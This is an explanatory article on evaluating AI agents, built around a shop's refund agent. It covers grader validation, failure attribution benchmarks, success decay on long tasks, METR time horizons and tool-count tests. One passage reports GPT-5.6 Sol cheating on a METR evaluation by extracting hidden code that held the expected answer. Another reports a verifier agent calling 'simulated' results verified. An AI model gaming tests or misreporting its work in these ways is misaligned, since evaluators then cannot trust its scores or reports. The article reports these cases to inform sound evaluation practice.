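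The shop's staff will make similar mistakes when they write its keys. A test case that every strong model fails is worth rechecking. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes examining such failures with a grader model that receives the transcript, the policy and the key. If the agent clearly broke an explicit rule, the grader counts the failure as the agent's own. If not, the grader considers whether the agent reasonably followed the user's instructions, in which case the key or the task may be at fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) instead has a model compare the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring code and the environment before any agent runs. The paper reports that unstated assumptions are most common in the instructions.

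### Validating a grader against people

The shop can test its grader model before relying on it.

1. Write each criterion as a yes-or-no question and decide a few borderline cases in advance. "Does every amount in the email match a payment?" is easier to answer consistently than "Was the agent honest?"
2. Collect about 400 runs, including at least 100 with mistakes. A random 400 would contain only about 20, so add runs that complaints or other checks have flagged. These may be easier to spot than silent failures, so also make some near-misses by changing one detail of a correct run, such as the amount. *Veritas* generates its test cases in a similar way, from each task's reference actions. Include some runs in which the agent does nothing.
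3. Have two people label every run separately, without seeing each other's labels or the grader's. At two minutes a run, this takes each of them about 13 hours. If their kappa is low on some criterion, rewrite it or merge its labels, then label again. A grader can't be shown to match a standard that people don't share.
4. Have the two people settle their remaining disagreements. Use half of the labeled runs to improve the grader's instructions, and keep the other half for a single final test.
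5. In the final test, count missed mistakes and false alarms separately.

Suppose the final test contains 50 runs with mistakes and 150 correct ones. The grader catches 45 of the mistakes (90%) and wrongly fails 6 of the correct runs (4%). If those rates held for a week of live requests, it would flag 450 of the 500 mistakes and 380 of the 9,500 correct runs. Only 54% of its alarms would be real, and the apparent failure rate would be 8.3% instead of 5%. The shop can correct the estimate with the two rates from the test:

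$$\text{true failure rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.083 - 0.04}{0.90 - 0.04} = 0.05$$

The correction depends on how accurate those rates are. With 50 mistakes in the test, the real catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, and it could be lower for kinds of mistakes the sample didn't include. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the grader, the agent or the refund policy. Between tests, staff should label a few new runs each week, including some that the grader passed.

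## Find the step where a failed run went wrong

After a refund is graded as wrong, an engineer still has to find the step to fix. Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying, from the record of a failed run, the step that caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators doing this by hand needed an average of 20 minutes for each failed run of a retail agent. At that rate, the shop's 500 weekly mistakes would take about 167 hours.

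### Which step counts as the cause

Suppose a customer returns an unopened $60 lamp and asks for her money back. At step 2, the agent writes in its plan that she wants store credit. At step 4, it opens last year's refund policy, which allows only store credit. The current policy also allows a refund to her card. At step 6, the agent issues $60 of store credit, and at step 7, it emails her to say so.

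The earliest fault is at step 2, where the agent misread her message. Correcting only that step wouldn't have prevented the failure, because the old policy would still have led to store credit, and neither would correcting only step 4, because the plan would still have listed credit as what she wanted. Step 6 is the first step where a single correction would have worked, and researchers usually call this the decisive step. The customer first sees the failure at step 7.

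An engineer needs to find the earliest fault to prevent similar mistakes, and the decisive step to see where a check could still have protected this customer. The visible failure is the easiest to find, but it may be little help in finding the other two.

Studies differ in which errors they look for, so their scores aren't always comparable. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure, because several mistakes can combine, as they did with the lamp.

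### Who&When and its first methods

The standard benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents working on research-style questions, each labeled by humans with the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have a median length of 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. These runs have a median length of about 32 steps.

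Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model as the judge. The model can read the whole run at once and name the step with the mistake. It can read one step at a time and decide whether each is the mistake. Or it can repeatedly halve the run, each time keeping the half it judges to contain the mistake. Searching a 64-step run this way takes only six choices, but one wrong choice discards the half with the mistake. Wang and colleagues report that the best early scores were 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

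*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retested the three methods with GLM-5.2, a newer model. Searching by halves found the exact step in 31.5% of runs, going step by step in 27.2%, and reading everything at once in 17.9%. But reading everything at once came within three steps of the labelled step in 68.5% of runs, so an engineer could still use it to choose which part of a long record to read.

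### Newer methods

AgentRx gives the judge more evidence by first checking the run against rules. A model writes the rules from the tools' descriptions, the company's policy and the run so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies, such as a refund request, and a test, such as whether the amount matches the item's price. Code checks exact fields, and a model checks anything that depends on meaning. The judge then reads the run with a list of broken rules and the evidence for each.

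Barke and colleagues tested this on 39 failed runs from tau-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-5 as the judge. The list raised the judge's accuracy in finding the critical step from 29.9% to 42.7%. The gain was smaller on Magentic-One runs, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 36.4% at best. A version that writes all the rules in one go costs 18 cents per run, so the shop could screen its 500 weekly mistakes for $90.

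A broken rule can also lead the judge to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't. The checks flagged a content filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51, and the judge attributed the failure to the filter.

Other methods try to separate a mistake from its consequences by tracking which steps depend on which. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should go. The model sees the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agents' mistaken reasoning can't influence the description. FALAT then picks out suspicious steps and labels whether later steps build on them, repeat them, correct them, ignore them or introduce a new error. It drops suspicious steps whose effects never reached the final answer, keeps up to three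 of the rest, and judges whether correcting each would have produced the right answer. It found the decisive step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of the hand-built ones.

DeFA builds a similar map of how information moves through the run. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12. Another agent compares two rankings at step 16 and overlooks *Demon Slayer*, and the answer at step 19 gives five films in common instead of six. The judge follows the links between these steps, compares the table with the agent's reading of it, and identifies step 16 as the error. When Deng and colleagues removed the links that trace how errors spread but kept the same suspects, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

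Two other methods avoid most hand labeling. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, which learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so SOAP uses a small model's internal activations to learn what ordinary steps look like, and gives high scores to steps that fit that pattern badly. The highest-scoring step is often a consequence of the mistake, such as the last of several attempts to recover from a wrong click. SOAP therefore passes some of each step's score back to the earlier steps it draws on, using the model's attention patterns to estimate how the steps are connected. It still needs some labeled runs to choose its settings.

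OAT, a method by Yeh and colleagues, flags steps in a failed run that differ from what usually happens in successful runs. It needs only successful runs for training, and they used 100. It runs 200 to 5,000 times faster than methods that prompt a large model. However, an unusual step isn't necessarily wrong, so OAT might also flag a step that correctly handles a rare kind of refund.

### How good the best results are

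Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several recent models directly, without any of this machinery. Here are their two strongest results beside those of the newer methods, as the share of Who&When runs in which each found the exact step:

| Method | Hand-built | Algorithm-generated | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
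| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | 29.1% | 46.0% | – |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 34.5% | 47.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 35.7% | 52.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 39.3% | 46.0% | – |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | – | – | 52.7% |

The samples are too small to rank the methods. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on half the runs, and Zheng and colleagues seem to have used only 28 hand-built runs, judging by their percentages. If so, Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 of them, and its real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. If GPT-5.6 Terra's two scores held for all 184 runs, they would average about 47%, not far below DeFA's 52.7% with GLM-5.2. A strong model with a plain prompt may do nearly as well as a weaker model with an elaborate method.

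Long runs remain difficult. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA beat the other methods tested, but its accuracy was only 17.2%.

DeFA did much better on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, finding the faulty step in 80.3% of 300 text runs. But the runs in that benchmark failed because an error was injected at a known step, and the injection can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word classifier that scored each step without seeing the task or any other step. It picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one of those systems, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the injected error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was almost always correct. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after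 the error. A high score on injected errors may therefore be a poor guide to how a judge would do on the shop's own failures.

### What happened in 95 failed runs

The 95-run study by Wang and colleagues, from November 2026, also covers what happened after each fault. It takes 88 of its runs from Who&When and seven from another collection. A separate instance of Claude annotated each run by reading it in full and filling in a 38-field form. The researchers have not yet measured how well Claude's records agree with human ones, but they did compare its choice of earliest fault with Who&When's human labels. The two were within one step in 59% of runs. In 37 of the 88, Claude chose an earlier step, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the labeled step acted on.

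Faults occurred a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the failure surfaced a median of 5.5 steps later. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a lookup result or a file path. In 11%, an agent misread or ignored an observation.

Evidence against the error was available in 68 runs (72%), but in 60 of those (88%) no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

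In 34 runs, agents noticed a problem and responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent got stuck again in a slightly different way. The refund agent would do the same if it retried a rejected payment while still believing that the kettle cost $40.

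Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

Claude also judged which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it. Several controls could apply to one run, but Claude chose one as the most direct.

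| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
| Goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Rechecking a belief against the outside system | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule that stops a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
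| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Policy rules that block actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests of the result | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separating untrusted data from instructions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Checkpoints score so low because they don't detect errors. Restoring one could have helped in the 35 runs only if something else had detected the error first.

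These are judgments about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The sample also differs from a refund desk because in 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system. Rules that block actions would probably matter more for an agent that can spend money.

### Harness crashes blamed on agents

The content filter also affects Who&When's labels, because it cut short 26 of the 58 hand-built runs by rejecting a model call. The harness wrote the final answer in 25 of those runs. Who&When attributes the failure to the orchestrator in four of the 25 and to another agent, mostly the web browser, in the other 21. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's annotation.

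Some of those labels may be fair, because an agent can make a mistake before a crash. But a method that learns to attribute failures to the web browser will score well on these runs even if it never detects the crash. These runs count toward every score on the full hand-built set. An engineer at the shop could make the same mistake by rewriting the agent's instructions when the real problem was a rejected model call.

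### What a failure category adds

Once the shop has diagnosed a few dozen runs, it can sort them by type of failure and count each type. The best-known list of failure types is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. Its 14 failure modes cover problems with the task or system design (such as repeating steps), between agents (such as withholding information), and with verification (such as stopping too early).

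Counting failures by category can show where to start. In the retail runs that Barke and colleagues studied, the most common of nine categories, at 33%, was a request that left out information the agent needed. This suggests looking at when the agent asks questions. However, their automatic judge never identified that category correctly in these runs, so a count based on its labels would have missed the largest group.

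You can't choose a fix from a failure's category alone, because the same symptom can have many causes. In the 95-run study, Claude assigned MAST's "incorrect verification" category to 44 runs. The underlying causes were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs, four misread observations and two faulty task descriptions. Telling the verifier to be more careful wouldn't address most of these. To catch a fabrication, the verifier needs to see where the claimed fact came from. After a corrupted handoff, it needs the user's original request, because otherwise it may be checking the answer to a different question.

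The category assigned to a failure may not be its cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) notes that MAST's creators found verification failures frequently in successful runs too. The paper argues that reading a finished record can't separate what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it, and that a causal claim needs a rerun.

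### A diagnostic procedure

1. Check the harness log for crashes, time limits and final answers that the harness wrote itself. Fix any such fault, but keep looking for an earlier mistake by the agent.
2. Before reading the steps, write down what a correct run would have done. For the lamp, the agent should have refunded $60 to the customer's card under the current policy.
3. Start from the wrong outcome and trace it backward. The store credit at step 6 leads to the old policy at step 4 and the plan at step 2.
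4. Run automatic rules over the record. If the run is long, ask a strong model for suspects too, and read a few steps on either side of each one it names.
5. Judge each suspect by what the agent could have known at that step, as the instructions in *CoLFA* (2026) require. Then check whether a later step fixed the mistake and whether an unbroken chain leads from it to the failure. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has its judge quote evidence for both.
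6. Rerun the agent with the suspected step corrected.

Unlike replaying one decision with one changed input, the last step lets the agent continue to the end of the task, so it needs test copies of the payment and email systems. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a protocol for this, tested in a simulated retailer's back office. The protocol restores the system to its state just before the chosen step, replaces one action and lets the same agent continue five times. It also lets the agent continue five times after repeating its original action, since an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the correction. Thirteen models were given 62 failed runs to repair, and the best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Five of the runs could not be repaired by any model.

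The restored state has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states several times in an environment where tools failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but at the higher failure rate they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator. An engineer should therefore first rerun without any change and compare the copies with the original run as well as with each other.

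For the lamp, the engineer might run 20 continuations of each kind and get these results:

| Step corrected | Correct refunds with the original action | Correct refunds with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plan (step 2) | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Policy (step 4) | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Plan and policy together | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Payment (step 6) | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Correcting the payment works every time, but replacing a wrong payment with the right one would fix almost any failed refund. This result shows where a check would help but doesn't explain why the agent went wrong. The small gains from correcting only the plan or only the policy could be due to chance. Correcting both works in 18 of 20 runs, so the shop should remove the agent's access to the old policy and change how the agent confirms what a customer wants.

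## Measure how performance changes as tasks get harder

The kettle and lamp refunds were simple. Other customers return three items from two orders, or send back the replacement for a replacement. An agent that does well on simple refunds may fail on these. Before the shop lets it handle them, the staff need to know how fast its success rate falls as requests get harder, and what makes them hard.

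### Sources of difficulty

A task can be hard because it takes many steps that each need the result of the one before, or because the agent has many tools to choose from or several that look alike. The prompt may also be full of earlier messages, several rules may apply at once, or the customer may have left something out. These difficulties usually increase together. A complaint about four orders takes more tool calls than a complaint about one, but it also puts more text in the prompt and brings in more rules, so if the agent fails, you can't tell which of these caused the failure.

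The time a skilled person needs is a common measure of difficulty, but it combines different kinds of difficulty and can mislead. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) notes that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

The shop can separate the sources by writing a ladder for each one, which is a series of refund tasks that get harder in one respect only:

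| Source of difficulty | Easy | Harder | Hardest | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | The price is on the order | The kettle replaced an earlier one, and the price is on that order | The price is eight replacements back | Tools, rules, length of prompt |
| Tools | 4 tools | 16 tools | 64 tools | Request, rules, length of prompt |
| History | No earlier messages | 20 messages about a delivery | 200 such messages | Steps, tools, rules |
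| Interacting rules | Damaged | Damaged and bought on sale | Damaged, bought on sale, and a gift | Policy text, steps, tools |
| Missing information | Customer names the order and the item | Names only the item | Names neither | Order records, tools, rules |

Each extra replacement adds an order record to the prompt, so longer chains also have a longer history. To keep length from affecting the results, the shop can pad the shorter chains with unrelated order records until all the prompts are the same length. At the top of the last ladder, the right response may be to ask the customer a question instead of giving a refund, so the answer key has to accept that.

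In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built ladders of this kind for web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, in a benchmark called HORIZON. They measure a task by its intrinsic horizon, the smallest number of actions that would complete it. For example, finding and buying headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions. If an agent makes 50 tool calls on a simple refund, the task is still short and the agent has done it badly.

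HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts required steps, such as extra permission checks, and breadth extension joins separate tasks into one. The chain of replacements is an example of depth. Three unrelated refunds in one email would be an example of breadth, and the harness could split that email into three runs.

In HORIZON, each level includes all the tasks from the level below. This keeps neighboring levels comparable but makes any drop in performance look smaller. If an agent succeeds on 90% of 20 short tasks and 50% of 20 longer ones, the combined score is 70%. The shop should report each level's new tasks separately.

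### The simplest model

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the run. Two steps then succeed with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps with probability

$$\text{success} = p^n$$

The kettle run had five model calls. At 99% per call, a run succeeds 95% of the time, which matches the shop's 5% failure rate. The longest run that still meets a target success rate $s$ is

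$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a target of 80% and $p = 0.99$, this gives 22 steps.

If the agent notices and repairs half its mistakes before they do harm, the rate of uncorrected errors drops from 1% to 0.5% per step:

| | No repair ($p$ = 0.99) | Repairs half (0.995) | Repairs nine in ten (0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 10 steps | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Success at 50 steps | 61% | 78% | 95% |
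| Success at 100 steps | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| Longest run at 80% success | 22 steps | 44 steps | 223 steps |
| Longest run at 50% success | 69 steps | 138 steps | 693 steps |

Halving the rate of uncorrected errors doubles the length of task the agent can handle at any given success rate. Correcting errors therefore helps a lot on long tasks, but on a five-step refund, halving that rate would only raise success from 95% to 97.5%.

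### Collapse within sixteen steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four artificial kinds of task and analyzed 10,664 trajectories. In one kind, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each item to learn which came next, much like tracing a kettle back through its replacements. Here are five of the models on that task:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
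|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the nine models scored 100% on two-step tasks, and none scored above 33% on sixteen-step tasks. Every score is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts, and small differences between models mean little.

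Mittal concludes that success follows $p^n$, and that curve fit better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the chain results fall much faster than $p^n$ predicts. If Qwen2.5-72B had a constant error rate, a score of 87% at eight steps would imply about 75% at sixteen, but it scored 13%. Its steps must have become less reliable as the run went on. Across the pooled long runs, Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after a mistake. Some of this was a formatting problem. In 21% of runs, the model at some point produced output that the harness couldn't read as an action.

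Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step benchmark tasks from an average reliability of 61% per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%, so these figures are best ignored.

Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of prompt length, using the three kinds of task that supply the agent's instructions. One gave an instruction per turn and kept the full history. Another did the same but kept only a short summary and the latest turns. The last put every instruction into a single message. Success fell fastest with the shortened history. With the single message, it started lower but fell at about the same rate as with the full history. Mittal infers that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the text. That inference seems too strong, because shortening the history also removed the agent's own earlier work. The results are still a good reason to test before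 trimming prompts to save money.

Giving the agent a notepad may not help either. Khanal and colleagues added one whose contents stayed in the prompt, and none of the ten models they tested did better on long tasks with it. An agent can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. In one of HORIZON's web examples, an agent filtered for new items as instructed, but after many pages it put a refurbished one in the cart.

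The HORIZON results show drops as abrupt as Mittal's in somewhat newer models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Success rates held steady or slipped a little over the first extensions and then fell sharply. The sharp fall came after very few extensions on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks. A tester who stopped one level before the drop would have seen little sign of it.

### Where longer tasks barely matter

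Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in three fields and four bands of human time, and ran ten models with downloadable weights on them, for 23,392 runs in all. These are the average scores:

| Field | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

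The scores include partial credit for finished subtasks, so 0.44 doesn't mean 44% of runs succeeded. The harness also ended any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, and long software tasks probably reached that limit more often than document tasks.

Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 fully completed 80% to 83% of the longest tasks, compared with 8% for the two weakest models.

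Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than $p^n$ predicts. They assume that tasks in the third band take about four times as many steps as those in the first. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, which predicts 33% in the third band, but it passed only 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. Mistral Small, for instance, was predicted to pass 30% and passed 63%. The factor of four is a guess, so these results don't refute $p^n$, but they don't support a faster decline either.

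Another of their figures suggests that the longest tasks were harder from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent finished the first subtask rose from 1% in the shortest band to 25% in the longest, and errors compounding over many steps can't explain failures that early.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

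METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls.

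These estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, except the last, which Cotra (2026), a METR employee, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
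| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

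An agent's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. If success followed $p^n$ with a constant error rate, the ratio would be only 3.1.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half its tasks and 95% on the other half. Because of the harder half, average success falls to 80% after about 10 steps, but it doesn't reach 50% until about 56 steps. The ratio between those two lengths is nearly six, even though the error rate within each task never changes.

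A refund desk needs a success rate well above 80%. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two points gives a 95% horizon of under four minutes. That figure is rough, because tasks that short have little effect on the fit. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, since measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

### Why long tasks strain the method

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and estimates for the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

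Cheating also makes these measurements less reliable. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to R&D World, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust.

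The human times can be wrong too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation the reanalysis tried, so the speed of progress is better established than any one model's horizon.

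Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found almost no difference between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

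METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Naam calculates that the extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

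### Sixteen steps and a working week

Agents collapse within sixteen steps in one study and finish a week's work in another, and much of that gap comes from the models. Mittal's nine models were small or old by 2026, and under $p^n$, increasing per-step success from 99% to 99.9% raises the 50% limit from 69 steps to 693. The studies also measure length differently, one in steps and the other in hours of human work. A coding agent can write a whole program in one step, so a day of human work may take it fewer steps than the hours suggest. A 50% horizon also counts a model as able to do tasks that it fails half the time.

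Even so, a week of work probably takes far more than sixteen steps. To succeed half the time on a 1,000-step task, an agent can leave errors uncorrected on at most 0.07% of steps. If it made mistakes on 1% of steps, it would have to correct 93% of them. Software work makes this possible because the agent can run its program, see a test fail and fix the cause. METR describes a typical long task as debugging in which each fix reveals the next problem. Mittal doesn't describe any similar feedback in the chain task, so an agent that made a mistake might not have been able to tell.

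I think feedback explains a good part of the difference, but none of these studies changed the feedback alone. The shop could test this on its ladder of replacements with two versions of the refund tool. One would accept any amount, and the other would return an error when the amount didn't match the item's price. If the agent recovers on long chains only with the second version, it can repair its errors but needs to be told about them.

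### Does the number of tools matter?

The refund agent has four tools, and other departments want to add theirs. The shop can test how extra tools affect the agent before agreeing. It runs each of 400 different refund requests with 4, 16 and 64 tools. In one set of runs, the added tools are unrelated to refunds, such as one that books a courier. In the other, they resemble the refund tool, with names like `issue_credit` and `reverse_charge`. The harness shuffles the tool list for every request in case the model favors tools near the top.

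Sixty more descriptions also make the prompt longer. To keep the length fixed, the shop pads the smaller lists with irrelevant text. Suppose the agent then gets these shares of refunds right:

| Tools offered | Added tools unrelated | Added tools similar |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 95% |
| 16 | 94% | 91% |
| 64 | 93% | 82% |

With 400 requests in each cell, the drop from 95% to 93% has a margin of about 3 points, so it could be chance. The drop to 82% has a margin of about 4 points and is clearly real. In this example, similarity between tools causes the larger drop, so the shop could add the courier tool but should merge or rename the ones that look like refunds. The engineer should also check whether the extra failures involve the wrong tool or the wrong amount, because better names would fix only the wrong tool choices.

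### Setting a task limit

A limit should come from the success rate the shop needs, measured at each level of difficulty. Suppose the shop wants at least 90% of refunds to be right at every length it allows. It tests 200 requests at each of four lengths, counted in model calls, and checks its logs to see how common each length is:

| Model calls | Correct | 95% range | $p^n$ prediction from first row | Requests a week | Mistakes a week |
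|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 94–99% | – | 8,000 | 240 |
| 10 | 94.5% | 90–97% | 94% | 1,200 | 66 |
| 20 | 87% | 82–91% | 89% | 480 | 62 |
| 40 | 59% | 52–66% | 78% | 320 | 131 |

The limit is ten calls, the longest level at which the whole range stays above 90%. The simple model works well up to 20 calls but badly overestimates success at 40. The shop can therefore use it to choose which lengths to test, but shouldn't allow a length it hasn't tested. A limit based on 50% success would have allowed the longest requests, 41% of which the agent gets wrong.

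Giving the 800 longer requests to staff would remove 193 of the 500 weekly mistakes, if the staff made none of their own. At ten minutes each, the requests would take them about 133 hours a week. The shop might prefer to spend some of that time on a refund tool that rejects wrong amounts, then test again to see whether it can raise the limit.

The number of calls a request will take is unknown at the start, so the limit has to use a proxy that code can check, such as the number of linked orders. A cap on model calls in the harness can catch requests that take more calls than expected.

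Actions need a stricter limit when mistakes do more harm. If the shop wants to show 99% success on refunds above $200, it needs about 300 test runs in a row without a mistake. It has to repeat those runs whenever it changes the model or the set of tools.

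## Measure whether the agent behaves the same way each time

The tests behind the task limit ran each request once, so they can't show whether the agent would handle the same request correctly again. Suppose two agents each get 90% of refunds right. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of getting any request right. The other is steady and always succeeds on the same 90% of requests but always fails on the rest, all of which are gift orders. Staff can take over gift orders from the steady agent, but the erratic agent could fail on any request, so no such division of work would help.

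### At least once or every time

There are two common ways to score repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$ and the runs are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

A tester works these out for each task and then averages over tasks.

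| Agent | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 90% |

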